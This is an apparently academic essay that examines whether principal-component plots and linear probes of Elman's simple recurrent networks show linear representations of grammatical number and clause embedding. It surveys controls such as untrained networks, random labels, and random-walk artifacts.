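The formula shows how far the architecture itself favours constant displacements. If the network reads word $b$ instead of word $a$, the input to the hidden units changes by $W(x_b - x_a)$, which is the same vector in every context. The resulting change in activation depends on context only because of the squashing function $\sigma$. For example, a unit's activation rises by 0.23 when its total input rises from 0 to 1, but by only 0.03 when the input rises from 3 to 4.

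The effect of a subject several words back reaches the current hidden state only through $U$ and $\sigma$, which are applied again at every word and can turn, stretch or shrink the difference each time. The lasting gap between 8c and 8d is therefore more interesting than the separation of three verbs the network has just read.

Elman comes nearest to stating a displacement claim outright in the 1995 chapter, where he discusses his older network from 1990. He wrote that states for *boy* as a subject lie closer to each other than to states for *boy* as an object, that the same holds for *girl*, and that the same dimension separates subjects from objects for all nouns. He had already made the point in 1990 with two names, saying that two occurrences of *John* stand in the same spatial relation to each other as the corresponding occurrences of *Mary*. These states form the kind of parallelogram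 that later became famous with *king* and *queen*, except that each pair here comes from one word in different contexts.

The evidence Elman showed for a shared dimension was a pair of cluster trees, one for *boy* and one for *girl*, which were organised similarly with some exceptions. Such trees cannot establish this. Suppose that *boy* moves from (0, 0) as a subject to (1, 0) as an object, while *girl* moves from (10, 0) to (10, 1). Both move a distance of 1, so their trees look alike, but they move at right angles to each other. Elman may well have been right, and the 1991 plot of noun roles is compatible with his claim, but he stated it as a finding without publishing the comparison of directions that would support it.

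Elsewhere in the chapter, he emphasised how much the states vary. One plot shows the hidden states along components 1 and 2 for eight sentences with the verb *burns* and different subjects, including *John*, *lion* and *museum*. These words do not all belong to the 1991 vocabulary, so component 2 here is not the number axis of the earlier plots. The state after *burns* differed slightly with the subject. Elman likened this to the way *run* has a slightly different sense for a person and a rabbit, though he noted that the simulation did not use the differences.

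He found the same sensitivity between clauses and called it leaky recursion. In the SRN, words at one level of a sentence can affect the states at another, whereas a recursive procedure in a programming language keeps the values at each level separate. Elman regarded this as an advantage for language, since a relative clause describes a noun outside it. He cited simulations with Jill Weckerly in which an SRN handled centre-embedded sentences better when the meanings of the nouns and verbs constrained which could go together. The constraints pushed the hidden states further apart, which preserved the information better. If this leakage affects the coding of subject number, the shift from singular to plural will vary with the surrounding words, and the displacement claim can hold only approximately.

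The 1995 chapter describes the plots in somewhat firmer language than the original paper. In 1991 Elman wrote that component 2 played an important role in marking the number of the main subject, but in the chapter he wrote that it encodes that number. He also wrote there that the weights create attractors, states towards which the network tends to move, although in 1990 he had listed which attractors develop as an open question. The chapter includes no new measurements on either point.

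### Descriptions in later surveys

In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2018) treat Elman's experiments as an early example of such analysis. In a historical note, they credit him with showing that networks capture number agreement and learn word representations that reflect lexical and syntactic categories. They also list methods he used that are still in use, such as plotting activations over time, clustering words by their hidden states, and projecting states onto dimensions that turn out to capture number or the objects a verb takes.

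That last item is the closest Belinkov and Glass come to crediting Elman with a linear result, and it is accurate, since he projected the states and saw the features. They do not infer that the features are linear throughout the space. They discuss his plots under visualisation, and note that the quality of such work is hard to evaluate and that authors often rely on a few examples. They review classifiers trained on hidden states in a separate section.

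*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms behind a network's behaviour. Its historical section includes work that predates the field's name, such as Elman's use of PCA to analyse the trajectories of an SRN's hidden states as the network processed a sentence. The survey's discussion of the LRH does not mention Elman. It supports the weaker form of the hypothesis with evidence from linear probes, from steering models along single directions, and from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break hidden states down into large numbers of candidate features.

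Neither survey credits Elman with showing linearity, although the operation he used is part of the modern definition. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, the projection $\phi^\top h(x)$ onto a concept's direction $\phi$ approximately measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding $\phi$ to the state changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The height of a point in Elman's plot of component 2 is a projection of this kind, with $u_2$ in place of $\phi$, except that the mean is subtracted. Elman computed this projection for four sentences and did not add $u_2$ to any state.

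## What a principal-component plot can and cannot prove

A plot such as Elman's makes it easy to confuse three claims, none of which entails the next. The first is that the hidden states differ mostly along a few directions. The second is that a feature such as grammatical number separates the states along one of the plotted axes. The third, which is the one that matters for the linear representation hypothesis, is that the network represents the feature as a direction that stays the same throughout a sentence and across sentences.

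### Two codes with the same components

Suppose a network tracks only whether the main-clause subject is singular or plural and whether the current word is inside a relative clause. Let $n$ be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let the embedding depth $d$ be 0 in the main clause and 1 in a relative clause. Code A places the hidden state at $(n, 4d)$. Code B matches Code A in the main clause but places the hidden state at $(-n, 4)$ in a relative clause.

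| Subject | Depth | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| singular | 0 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| plural | 1 | (1, 4) | (−1, 4) |
| singular | 1 | (−1, 4) | (1, 4) |

Both codes produce the same four points, which have a mean of (0, 2), a horizontal variance of 1, a vertical variance of 4, and no correlation between the coordinates. PCA therefore returns the same components for both codes. The first is the vertical axis, with 80% of the variance, and the second is the horizontal axis, with 20%. A cluster tree would also have the same shape for both.

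In the main clause, the direction for number is the plural state minus the singular one, (2, 0), so the natural rule is to answer "plural" whenever the first coordinate is positive. At depth 1, this rule is always right in code A and always wrong in code B. No other linear rule works for code B at both depths. Its two plural states average (0, 2), and so do its two singular states, so a line separating the plurals from the singulars would need to have (0, 2) on both sides. Code B still encodes number, since the formula $n = x(1 - y/2)$ recovers it from the coordinates $(x, y)$ at both depths, but the formula is not linear because it multiplies the two coordinates.

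In code B, two dimensions hold all the variance, but no single axis separates singular from plural at both clause depths. A plot of only the main-clause states would still show number separating perfectly on component 2.

Sign reversals of this kind can easily arise in an SRN. If a hidden unit has a negative weight from its own context unit, a higher value at one word lowers its value at the next, so a difference carried by that unit alone changes sign with every word.

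Labels can distinguish the two codes even though the covariance cannot, and Elman labelled his points by word and sentence. In his plot of *boy who boys chase chases boy* and its plural counterpart, one path stayed above the other throughout the relative clause, which counts against a reversal there. He did not plot such a pair with two levels of embedding, or with a relative clause whose subject is *who*, as in *boy who chases boys*.

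Larger datasets have the same problem. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on PCA in neuroscience, presents three datasets with identical principal components: a single bell-shaped cloud of points, a mixture of several such clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. PCA captures all the structure of the single cloud. It can misdescribe the mixture, because its axes must be perpendicular and the clouds may stretch in directions that are not. For the dinosaur, it returns two axes, although all the points lie along one curved line.

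### Variance and use

In a note to the 1991 paper, Elman wrote that the new axes correspond to the location of "meaningful activity (defined in terms of variance)". Variance measures how far the states move along an axis, but not how strongly the rest of the network responds to that movement. If an output unit's total input is the weighted sum $v \cdot h$, the two quantities are related by

$$\mathrm{Var}(v \cdot h) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (v \cdot u_k)^2.$$

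Each component contributes its variance $\lambda_k$ times the square of its weight in the output unit. A component with variance 0.01 and weight 20 contributes 4, as much as a component with variance 4 and weight 1. A component with zero weight contributes nothing, whatever its variance. In code A, the choice between *chase* and *chases* depends only on the horizontal axis, so the component with 80% of the variance could have no effect on it.

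The formula covers only the next prediction, but an SRN also feeds its state forward to later steps. After *boy who boys*, the number of *boy* doesn't affect the next word, but it determines whether the verb after that is singular or plural. A component can therefore be essential to a later prediction even if it is useless for the next one. Variance can also exist without being useful. In Elman's plots, successive relative clauses occupied different positions, although no prediction depended on the difference.

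In *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of the same input, and tried to give every feature the same role in the task. Features that were simpler to compute, or that the networks learned earlier, accounted for more of the variance in the hidden states, even when the networks had learned all the features equally well. PCA on such a network would rank the simple features first. In a 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues showed that these biases can distort conclusions from PCA and other common analyses.

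Elman's training schedule could have had a similar effect. His network saw only simple sentences in the first phase, so it needed number and verb class before it met any relative clause. This order may partly explain why number and verb class appeared on the first three components, while the plot of embedding used component 11. Testing this by changing the schedule would be hard, because his pilot networks failed to learn when the full range of sentences was present from the start.

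Discarding small components can also mislead people who simplify a network to explain it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of nested brackets. These resemble nested relative clauses, because each closing bracket must match an earlier opening one. They then replaced parts of the trained models' internal states with low-dimensional or clustered versions. The simplified models could closely match the originals' predictions on strings like those in the training data, but were less faithful on tests of generalisation to new structures. A two-component plot of Elman's network might likewise account for short sentences but leave out what the network needs for more deeply nested ones.

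### Choosing component 11 out of 70

Elman chose his components after inspecting the trajectories. With 70 available, some will show a tidy pattern by accident.

Sentence 10d, *boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy*, has three levels of clause. If the three levels fell in random order on each component, two of the six possible orders would run from shallow to deep or the reverse, so about 23 of the 70 components would appear to encode depth by chance. For number, comparing 8c and 8d gives four gaps between singular and plural before the main verb. If the sign of each gap were random, all four would agree on one component in eight, or about nine of the 70. The number agreeing by chance would probably be higher, because neighbouring states in a sentence are not independent.

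Elman's patterns are more specific than these minimal ones. The gap between singular and plural also closed at the main verb, and the figure for each clause repeated word by word. Both details make an accident less likely, but we can't tell how much less likely without seeing the other components. Component 2 is also less suspect than component 11 in one respect, because anyone who started with the largest components, as Elman advised, would have reached it almost immediately.

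A feature with little variance can still control the output, but a low-ranked component has a less stable axis. PCA separates two components only by the difference in their variances. If the variances are equal, any pair of perpendicular axes in the same plane fits equally well, and if they are nearly equal, a slightly different sample of sentences can rotate the axes. Lower-ranked components usually have closer variances, so the pattern on component 11 in one sample might be spread over components 10 to 12 in another.

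The usual remedy is to choose the component using one half of the sentences and measure the separation on the other half. Another is to report the separation on all 70 components. Elman partly did this by reporting that the embedding pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, but he gave no measurements.

### Random walks and smooth signals

PCA can also produce regular patterns from data that contain no features at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a point that takes a random step at each moment:

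$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t,$$

where the steps $\xi_t$ are independent and average zero. They proved that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, component $k$ accounts for a share

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

of the variance. The first component alone has about 61%, the first two have 76%, and the first 12 have 95%. The variance is concentrated in this way because positions close together in time share most of their steps, so slow changes dominate.

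The projections are also smooth. Along component $k$, a random walk of $n$ steps follows the curve $\cos(\pi k t/n)$. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting component 2 against component 1 gives a parabola, and other pairs of components give loops known as Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the projections matched these curves closely. Someone who did not know the data came from a random walk might take the parabola as evidence of a process with a turning point halfway through.

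*PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training* warns about plots of a network's weights during training. It compares random-walk theory with a simple linear model and with ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, and finds that the variances of the principal components resemble those of a random walk with drift. *The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the warning to hidden states in transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the state it receives, so the path from layer to layer can also resemble a random walk. According to the post, an analyst who finds such a resemblance has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

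The random-walk result is less of a threat to Elman's components. He had 70 dimensions and a final training set of about 60,000 words, while the proof assumes more dimensions than steps. An SRN also forgets, whereas a random walk keeps every step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed a forgetful walk too, in which

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t, \qquad \lambda_k \approx \left[\frac{4\pi^2 k^2 (1-\alpha)}{n^2} + \alpha^2\right]^{-1}.$$

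With $\alpha = 0.5$, the walk loses half its position at every step. If $n$ is 60,000, the first term in the brackets is below 0.0001 for all of the first 70 components, while the second is 0.25. The components would have almost equal variances, so none would stand out. This is a rough guide, since the formula rests on the same assumption about dimensions. The danger is greater when PCA is run on a single long path whose state changes slowly. In a comment on *The purposeful drunkard*, one reader conjectured that the effect disappears when the data combine several independent walks. If so, that would also favour analysing many separate sentences.

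Smoothness alone can have a similar effect. Dyer and Kording wrote their commentary on a 2023 paper by Shinn, *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, which showed that signals that vary smoothly in time or space produce oscillating components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Copies of one signal shifted in time do the same. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a small example. Every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, scaled by a factor $a_i$, so one component describes the whole population. But if neuron $i$ responds slightly early, by a time $\tau_i$, its activity becomes

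$$a_i\, z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t).$$

The slope of the signal, $z'(t)$, now appears as a second component, although the population still encodes only one thing.

The shifts in that example arise because experimenters combine recordings of neurons from different sessions. An SRN's units can all be read after the same word, so its recordings don't have these shifts. Its states also jump between nouns and verbs instead of drifting smoothly, which makes phantom oscillations an unlikely explanation for Elman's paths.

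### Networks before training

A more relevant control for an SRN is the same network with its initial random weights. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland first reported that the hidden states of recurrent networks form clusters before training. In 1994 John Kolen used this fact to argue against treating clusters as information-processing states that the network had discovered. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater later used a statistical classifier to find useful structure in untrained SRNs. They called this architectural bias and recommended comparing networks before and after training.

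Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained where the clusters come from. If the initial weights are small, each word brings any two hidden states closer together, by at least a constant factor $C$ below 1. Let two word sequences end in the same $m$ words. After the network has read them, the distance between its states satisfies

$$\lVert h - h' \rVert \le C^m \sqrt{N},$$

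where $N$ is the number of hidden units. With $C = 0.5$, four shared words reduce the largest possible distance to a sixteenth. Sequences with the same recent words therefore end up close together. Tiño and Hammer (2003), in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that the states of such networks form fractal clusters, that is, clusters within clusters.

These clusters can be useful for prediction. Tiňo and colleagues ran a training sequence through an untrained network with random weights and divided its hidden states into at most 300 regions. For each region they counted which symbols came next, and they used the counts to predict a test sequence. They compared this method with trained networks and with Markov models, which predict from only the last few symbols. One of the two test sequences came from a laser in a chaotic regime, and the other from an artificial language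 in which each string of 1s and 2s is followed by matching 3s and 4s in reverse order, as in 122443. Matching the second half with the first is much like handling agreement across nested clauses.

The table gives the average loss per symbol for networks with 16 hidden units. Guessing at random among the four symbols would score 1, and lower is better.

| Predictor | Laser | Nested language |
|---|---|---|
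| Untrained network, with counts | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Best variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Best possible | not given | 0.477 |

Training added little on the laser data. On the nested language, the untrained network achieved about 60% of the possible improvement over guessing, and the trained network achieved about 90%. Tiňo and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure what a network has learned against both guessing and an untrained network.

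The 1991 paper has no plots from before training, but the theory suggests that an untrained network with small weights would show nearly the reverse of what Elman found for number. Sentences 8c and 8d share the words *who boys chase*, so the difference between their states should shrink during those words and then grow at the main verb, which is *chases* in one sentence and *chase* in the other. In the trained network, the gap lasted through the shared words and closed at the verb. Elman plotted only one axis, and the difference between *chases* and *chase* might lie along others. The match with the theory therefore cannot be exact, but the timing is still hard to attribute to random weights.

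The embedding plots are more vulnerable, because random weights could produce a repeated, shifted figure even if the network did not represent embedding. Every clause in those test sentences ends in *chases boy*, and the same words push even an untrained network towards similar states, so the figures for main and relative clauses would look alike. They would also be displaced from each other, because *boy* comes before the verb in a simple main clause and *who* comes before it in a relative clause.

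The second relative clause of 10d is harder to explain this way. After the second *who chases*, the last four words the network has read are *chases boy who chases*, the same as after the first. An untrained network should therefore put the two states close together, but Elman reported a further displacement. This makes 10d better evidence of learning than 10b, which has only one relative clause. However, component 11 probably has a small range, and a plot scaled to that range can make a small difference look large.

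### Does PCA depend on an arbitrary scale?

Another objection is that PCA depends on the choice of inner product, as Yao and colleagues point out. If we triple the recorded values of code A's first coordinate, the variance along that axis rises from 1 to 9, while the variance for depth remains 4. Number moves from component 2 to component 1, although the network has not changed.

A difference of means does not have this problem, but it can hide variation between contexts. In code B, the difference is (2, 0) at depth 0, (−2, 0) at depth 1, and zero when the two depths are pooled. Unlike PCA, this method also requires the analyst to choose a feature in advance.

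How much the scale problem affects a network depends on its architecture. Yao and colleagues argue that if one can change a network's weights without changing the function it computes, any measurement that changes as a result describes those particular weights, not the function. In a standard transformer's attention mechanism, for example, one can transform the query vectors by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key vectors. Every output stays the same, but the vectors' lengths, angles and principal components can change.

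An SRN with sigmoid units allows far less freedom. One can renumber the hidden units or flip a unit's value from $h_i$ to $1 - h_i$. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, negating all the weights and the offset that feed the unit flips it, and adjusting the outgoing weights and offsets cancels the effect. Flipping leaves the context units' starting value of 0.5 unchanged. Both changes preserve every distance between hidden states, so the variances stay the same and the components differ only in the order or sign of their entries. In general, one cannot rescale a unit or mix two units, because the sigmoid acts on each unit separately and fixes its range between 0 and 1.

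The objection therefore only slightly weakens Elman's use of PCA. The 0-to-1 scale is built into the network, although it is not the only reasonable one. It counts a change of 0.1 in one unit as equal to a change of 0.1 in any other, even if the output depends heavily on the first and not at all on the second. An analyst interested in behaviour could instead weight the units by their effect on the predictions, and might then find number or embedding in a component of a different rank.

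Yao and colleagues also raise a more serious problem for Elman. They accept that the geometry produced by training is a fact about the network in hand, but say that anyone who wants to generalise must show that it is stable across random starting weights and training runs. Their argument is about quantities that change when someone rewrites the weights, so it does not strictly apply to PCA on an SRN. The demand is still reasonable, because two networks can learn equally good predictions and distribute their variance differently. All the 1991 plots come from one trained network, and a second one might have shown grammatical number on component 5 or spread it over several components.

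### PCA as a source of hypotheses

These objections apply to treating the plots as proof much more than to using them to decide what to test. PCA can reveal a distinction the analyst did not think to label. It also made Elman's claim about number specific enough to check. Anyone with the network could fix component 2, generate new pairs of sentences that differ only in the subject's number, and measure whether the gap between them along that component keeps its sign and size until the main verb.

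More flexible methods can also mislead, because they can fit accidents of the data as well as real structure. Dyer and Kording point out that independent component analysis does not require perpendicular axes, and that other methods can find curved structure. But they also note that jPCA, a variant designed to find rotations in neural activity, has found rotations that were not there.

PCA gave Elman some protection against such accidents because he could choose only among 70 fixed axes. He computed them without number labels, from a training set that did not include sentences 8c and 8d. If he had instead searched for a direction that separated singular from plural in those two sentences, he would almost certainly have found one. The sentences supply only eight states before the main verb, and in 70 dimensions a linear boundary can separate any two groups totaling up to 71 points, unless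 the points happen to be specially aligned.

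## Decoding tests: whether a linear readout recovers the feature

In a decoding test, the analyst labels every hidden state in advance, fits one linear boundary between the labels, and counts how often the boundary correctly classifies states that were not used to fit it. Belinkov and Glass call this the most common way to connect parts of a network with linguistic properties. The fitted boundary is a linear probe, which some researchers call a diagnostic classifier.

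For subject number in Elman's network, the test would have four steps.

1. Freeze the weights, run sentences through the network, and save each hidden state from the subject noun to the word before the main verb. Label it singular or plural.
2. Set some of the sentences aside.
3. On the rest, choose the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that make the labels most probable under $P(\text{plural} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. This is logistic regression.
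4. Count the correct answers on the sentences set aside.

The probe uses all 70 units at once, so it can recover number even if PCA has spread it over several components, and it can cancel movements that the singular and plural paths share.

The interpretation of a high probe score depends on which sentences the analyst holds out. A probe fitted to Elman's published test sentences might have learned to distinguish *boy* from *boys* without finding a general difference between singular and plural. His vocabulary allows a better test, in which the probe is fitted on *boy*, *girl* and their plurals, then tested on *cat*, *dog* and their plurals. Testing the decoding claim also requires holding out whole constructions, because scores on main clauses alone cannot reveal a code for number that reverses in relative clauses.

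### Labels assigned at random

In a 1997 book chapter on a network that converts spelling into sound, John Bullinaria measured how well a linear probe can do simply because it has many adjustable weights. Unlike an SRN, the network has no memory. It receives a window of 13 letters and produces the sound of the middle one. It has 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task needs, and it learned all 2,998 training words, including exceptions such as *give* and *pint*.

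Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* showed that the first two principal components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters, but many exceptions appeared in the wrong group. Clustering likewise put *give* with *gibe* and *pint* with *tint*, although the network pronounced all four correctly. The first three components accounted for only 9.6, 7.8 and 6.7% of the variance.

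Bullinaria then tried canonical discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. With two groups, it amounts to fitting a linear probe. Its measure of success, $B/S$, is the share of the variance along the chosen direction that lies between the groups. A value of 1 means that each group falls at a single point along that direction. He applied the analysis to the long *i* of *pint* and the short *i* of *give*, then repeated it after assigning the words to two groups at random.

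| Hidden states | $B/S$, true groups | $B/S$, random groups | Expected for random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1 |
| 511 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The last column, which is not Bullinaria's, follows from simple arithmetic. For two groups, $B/S$ equals the proportion of variance in the labels that a linear regression on the hidden units explains. With shuffled labels for $n$ states in $d$ dimensions, this proportion averages $d/(n-1)$, with a maximum of 1. For 300 units and 511 states, that is 300/510, or 0.59. Most of the apparent structure in the random groups therefore came from the number of units.

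Elman's network has 70 units, so it would take about 7,000 distinct states to bring the figure down to 0.01. Even then, shuffling the label of each state separately would make the control too easy to beat, because all the states before a sentence's main verb share the same subject number and tend to resemble each other. A fair control assigns one random label to each sentence.

The direction that gave the true groups a $B/S$ of 0.98 also failed to classify new words properly, even when the network pronounced them correctly. When Bullinaria generated 14,766 more words and non-words to define the boundary better, the groups overlapped and $B/S$ fell to 0.83. He could remove the overlap by adjusting the direction step by step, but the words near the resulting boundary were not the ones for which the network's output was ambiguous. The same procedure could also separate random groups, though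 not in a network with only 30 hidden units.

The network already had a better readout, because each output unit's incoming weights define a linear probe fitted during training. In the 300-unit network, the direction from discriminant analysis was 113° from the direction given by the output weights, and the adjusted direction was 63° from it. With 30 hidden units, the angles were 24° and 3°. In the larger network, a direction that separated every example correctly was still far from the one the network used.

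### What an untrained network already contains

Random labels control for the probe's flexibility, but not for information the network retains without learning. The hidden state of an SRN with random weights still depends on recent words, so a probe could recover the subject's number from the state after *boys who*. A high score on the trained network is weak evidence that it learned the feature unless the same probe does worse on the network before training.

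The advantage of training should grow with the distance between the subject and the verb, as the untrained network's trace of the subject fades. It should also be clear when the probe is tested on nouns it was not fitted to. In an untrained network, nothing in the input weights for *boys* and *cats* marks both as plural, so a probe fitted to one pair of nouns should not work on another, and a plural direction that holds across nouns would have to come from training.

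Thornton (1994) raised a related problem for the cluster diagrams of Elman and others. Finch and Chater had found the same type of linguistically meaningful categories directly in the N-gram statistics of natural language, which are counts of short word sequences. A probe that recovers "noun" or "verb" from hidden states may therefore be recovering information available from counts of neighbouring words. This objection applies less to subject number, because a relative clause can separate a subject from its verb by more words than a short N-gram covers.

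### Discriminant analysis of an SRN

The work of Janet Wiles with Anthony Bloesch and Mark Ollila came closest to a labelled linear analysis in the early SRN literature. Wiles and Bloesch trained an SRN on sequences from the logical functions AND, OR and XOR (true if exactly one of its two inputs is true). The smallest finite-state machine for this task has six states, one for each combination of function and output. Wiles and Bloesch labelled the hidden states with these six states and ran canonical discriminant analysis.

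*Intersecting regions*, a 1992 conference paper by Wiles and Ollila, reinterpreted the result. The six clusters formed a grid, with the three functions side by side along the first discriminant component and the two outputs separated along the third. In this arrangement, the state "XOR with output 1" lies where the region for XOR crosses the region for output 1, so the network doesn't need a separate region for it.

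The decoding claim holds for the grid, at least in this plane, because one boundary separates output 0 from output 1 whichever function the network is computing, and the same boundaries separate the functions for both outputs. The analysis used only six unrelated labels, so the labels did not impose the grid. The output boundary is less surprising than the function boundaries because the network's output unit has to compute a weighted sum that separates 0 from 1.

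Wiles and Ollila also had some freedom to choose which components to plot. Six clusters can span five dimensions, and if they do, some two-dimensional projection of them will always look like a grid. Discriminant analysis limited the choice to ten pairs of components, far fewer than Elman had, but they plotted the first and third rather than the first two. A stricter test would fit the output boundary to the AND and OR states and check whether it also separates the XOR states. The plot does not include such a test, because all six groups contributed to the components.

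In their own experiment, Wiles and Ollila trained a feedforward network to reproduce descriptions of simple scenes. Each scene had two locations, each either empty or holding an object in one of three shapes and three colours, which gives $(3 \times 3 + 1)^2 = 100$ scenes. With 20 hidden units, the states again formed crossing regions for colours and for shapes. To the researchers' surprise, the states also formed separate regions for scenes with zero, one and two objects, although no output unit represented the count.

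When they reduced the hidden layer to 8 units, the regions for the count disappeared. They concluded that spare dimensions can preserve variation in the input that the task does not require. The number of objects is the number of active shape units in the 12-unit input, and a hidden layer of 20 units has room to copy the whole input. A probe for the count would have succeeded on the larger network without revealing anything about how the network did its task.

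### States of a finite-state grammar

Subject number has only two values, and a sentence can have too many other properties to list. A finite-state grammar is a cleaner case because it specifies everything about the earlier symbols that affects what can come next. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) trained SRNs on letter strings from a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had used to study human learning. A string such as TXS traces a path through numbered nodes, and each node except the last allows two letters. The same letter can lead to different nodes, so a network that uses only the current letter will predict the next one badly.

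A network with three hidden units learned the task from 60,000 strings. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues counted a letter as predicted if its output unit exceeded 0.3. The network accepted all 20,000 new grammatical strings, and of 130,000 random strings it accepted only the 260 that were grammatical. The main clusters of hidden states matched the nodes of the grammar, and each cluster contained the traces of the path that Elman had remarked on.

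Their accuracy test contains a decoding result that they did not describe as one. The output for a letter is $\sigma(v \cdot h + c)$, which exceeds 0.3 exactly when

$$v \cdot h + c > \ln(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85.$$

This is a linear boundary in the space of hidden states. The network's perfect score means that, for every letter, one such boundary separated the contexts that allowed the letter from the tested contexts that did not, regardless of the string's length or path. This result satisfies the decoding claim across contexts, but the architecture largely forces it, because an SRN whose hidden layer feeds the output units directly can predict correctly only if the next legal letters are linearly readable from its hidden states.

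The nodes themselves are a more demanding feature. Nodes 1 and 3 both allow X or S next, so predicting the next letter doesn't require distinguishing them, but the rest of the string depends on the node. In the successful three-unit network, the third unit had an activation of 0.28 after the T of *TXX*, at node 1, and 0.93 after the first X, at node 3. Some other three-unit networks gave the two nodes almost identical states and then could not distinguish the first X from the second.

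With 15 hidden units, the clusters mostly no longer matched the nodes. Only nodes 4 and 5 still had a single cluster each. The states for nodes 1, 2 and 3 split according to the preceding letter, even though that letter made no difference to the prediction. Only one arc leads to node 4, so its states all followed the same letter.

A linear probe for nodes would almost certainly succeed despite this division. The clusters for T and S at node 1 could be far apart and still lie on the same side of a boundary. The grammar has ten lettered arcs and a starting point, so if each produced one tight cluster, there would be 11 clusters in 15 dimensions. Unless they were specially aligned, a linear boundary could separate them into any two groups, including meaningless ones. A probe's success would therefore be weak evidence about the network, even though the nodes are more readable than a cluster tree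 suggests.

Traces of the path can also be useful. In another experiment, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a 15-unit network on only 21 strings of at most eight letters, so the possible next letters depended on how many came before. After *tssxxv*, the network gave P and V similar outputs, 0.54 and 0.48. After *tsssxxv*, which has one more *s*, the outputs were 0.02 and 0.97, because a string this long has room only for a final V. The same kind of trace was redundant in the first task but necessary in this one, and neither a cluster tree nor a probe can distinguish the two cases.

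Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also found that an SRN tends to lose information about an early letter if the intervening letters do not depend on it. The network can keep the information if the early letter even slightly affects the statistics of the intervening string. The states for the same embedded string are then similar but differ slightly depending on what came before, which the researchers described as shading. A labelled probe suits this kind of code better than clustering does, because it can easily read a small but consistent difference that does not form a separate branch in the cluster tree.

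### Belief states

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, by Shai and colleagues (2024), is a modern counterpart to this work, with linear regression in place of clustering. The regression aims at the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden node given everything observed so far:

$$b_t(i) = P(\text{node } i \mid x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

In the Reber task, the network always reads a string from the start, so the letters determine the current node, and the belief state is 1 for that node and 0 for all others. Someone who started reading halfway through and saw an X would have to divide the probability between nodes 2 and 3, because an X can lead to either. If the next letter were an S, they would know the X had led to node 3, because node 2 does not allow an S. In processes where such uncertainty persists, the possible belief states can form intricate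 patterns, including fractals.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict sequences from processes of this kind and looked for a matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \lVert W h_t + c - b_t \rVert^2.$$

They found that a linear regression could recover the belief states from the activations, even where the belief states formed a fractal pattern. This is a stricter test than separating the nodes. A classifier only has to put each state on the right side of a boundary, while the regression must recover the probabilities themselves, so the distances between states have to be right too.

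The regression's success is also less guaranteed than the readability of Reber's next letters. The probability of the next symbol is a weighted sum of the entries of $b_t$, but a transformer's output layer makes the logarithms of these probabilities linear in the final activations. Accurate prediction therefore does not by itself force the belief state to be linear in the activations. The regression would ignore any trace of the path that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues would have noticed in a cluster tree, because $W$ can give such a trace zero weight. Regression shows whether the relevant part of the states has a linear form, and clustering complements it by showing what else they contain.

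### When the label is wrong

A failed linear probe is evidence against a linear code only for the feature the analyst labelled. Lee and colleagues recount an example from 2023, when Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves from game records. Their linear probes did far better when the labels were "mine" and "yours" than when they were "black" and "white".

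The reason is that the colours change roles with every move. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Then the disc's colour, with +1 for black, is

$$c = m \times t.$$

If the network stores $m$ along one direction, a probe for colour works perfectly on Black's turns, and the same probe with its sign reversed works perfectly on White's turns, but no single linear rule works on both. The code that reverses number inside relative clauses has the same structure, except that here the reversal comes from the analyst's label.

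The formula also explains why a moderately good score can mislead. If the four combinations of $m$ and $t$ are equally common and form the corners of a square, a linear boundary can cut off one corner and classify three of the four correctly. This gives a score of 75%, well above the 50% expected by chance, on a feature that has no linear code. The colour probe would therefore pass a statistical test against chance, even though it does not satisfy the decoding claim.

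A linear probe could miss subject number in the same way. After *boy who boys*, a network might store the embedded subject's number along one direction and whether the main subject's number matches it along another. The network could compute the main subject's number from these two features, but a linear probe for that number would fail on a dataset with all four combinations of singular and plural subjects. A linear probe for whether the two numbers match would classify the same states perfectly.

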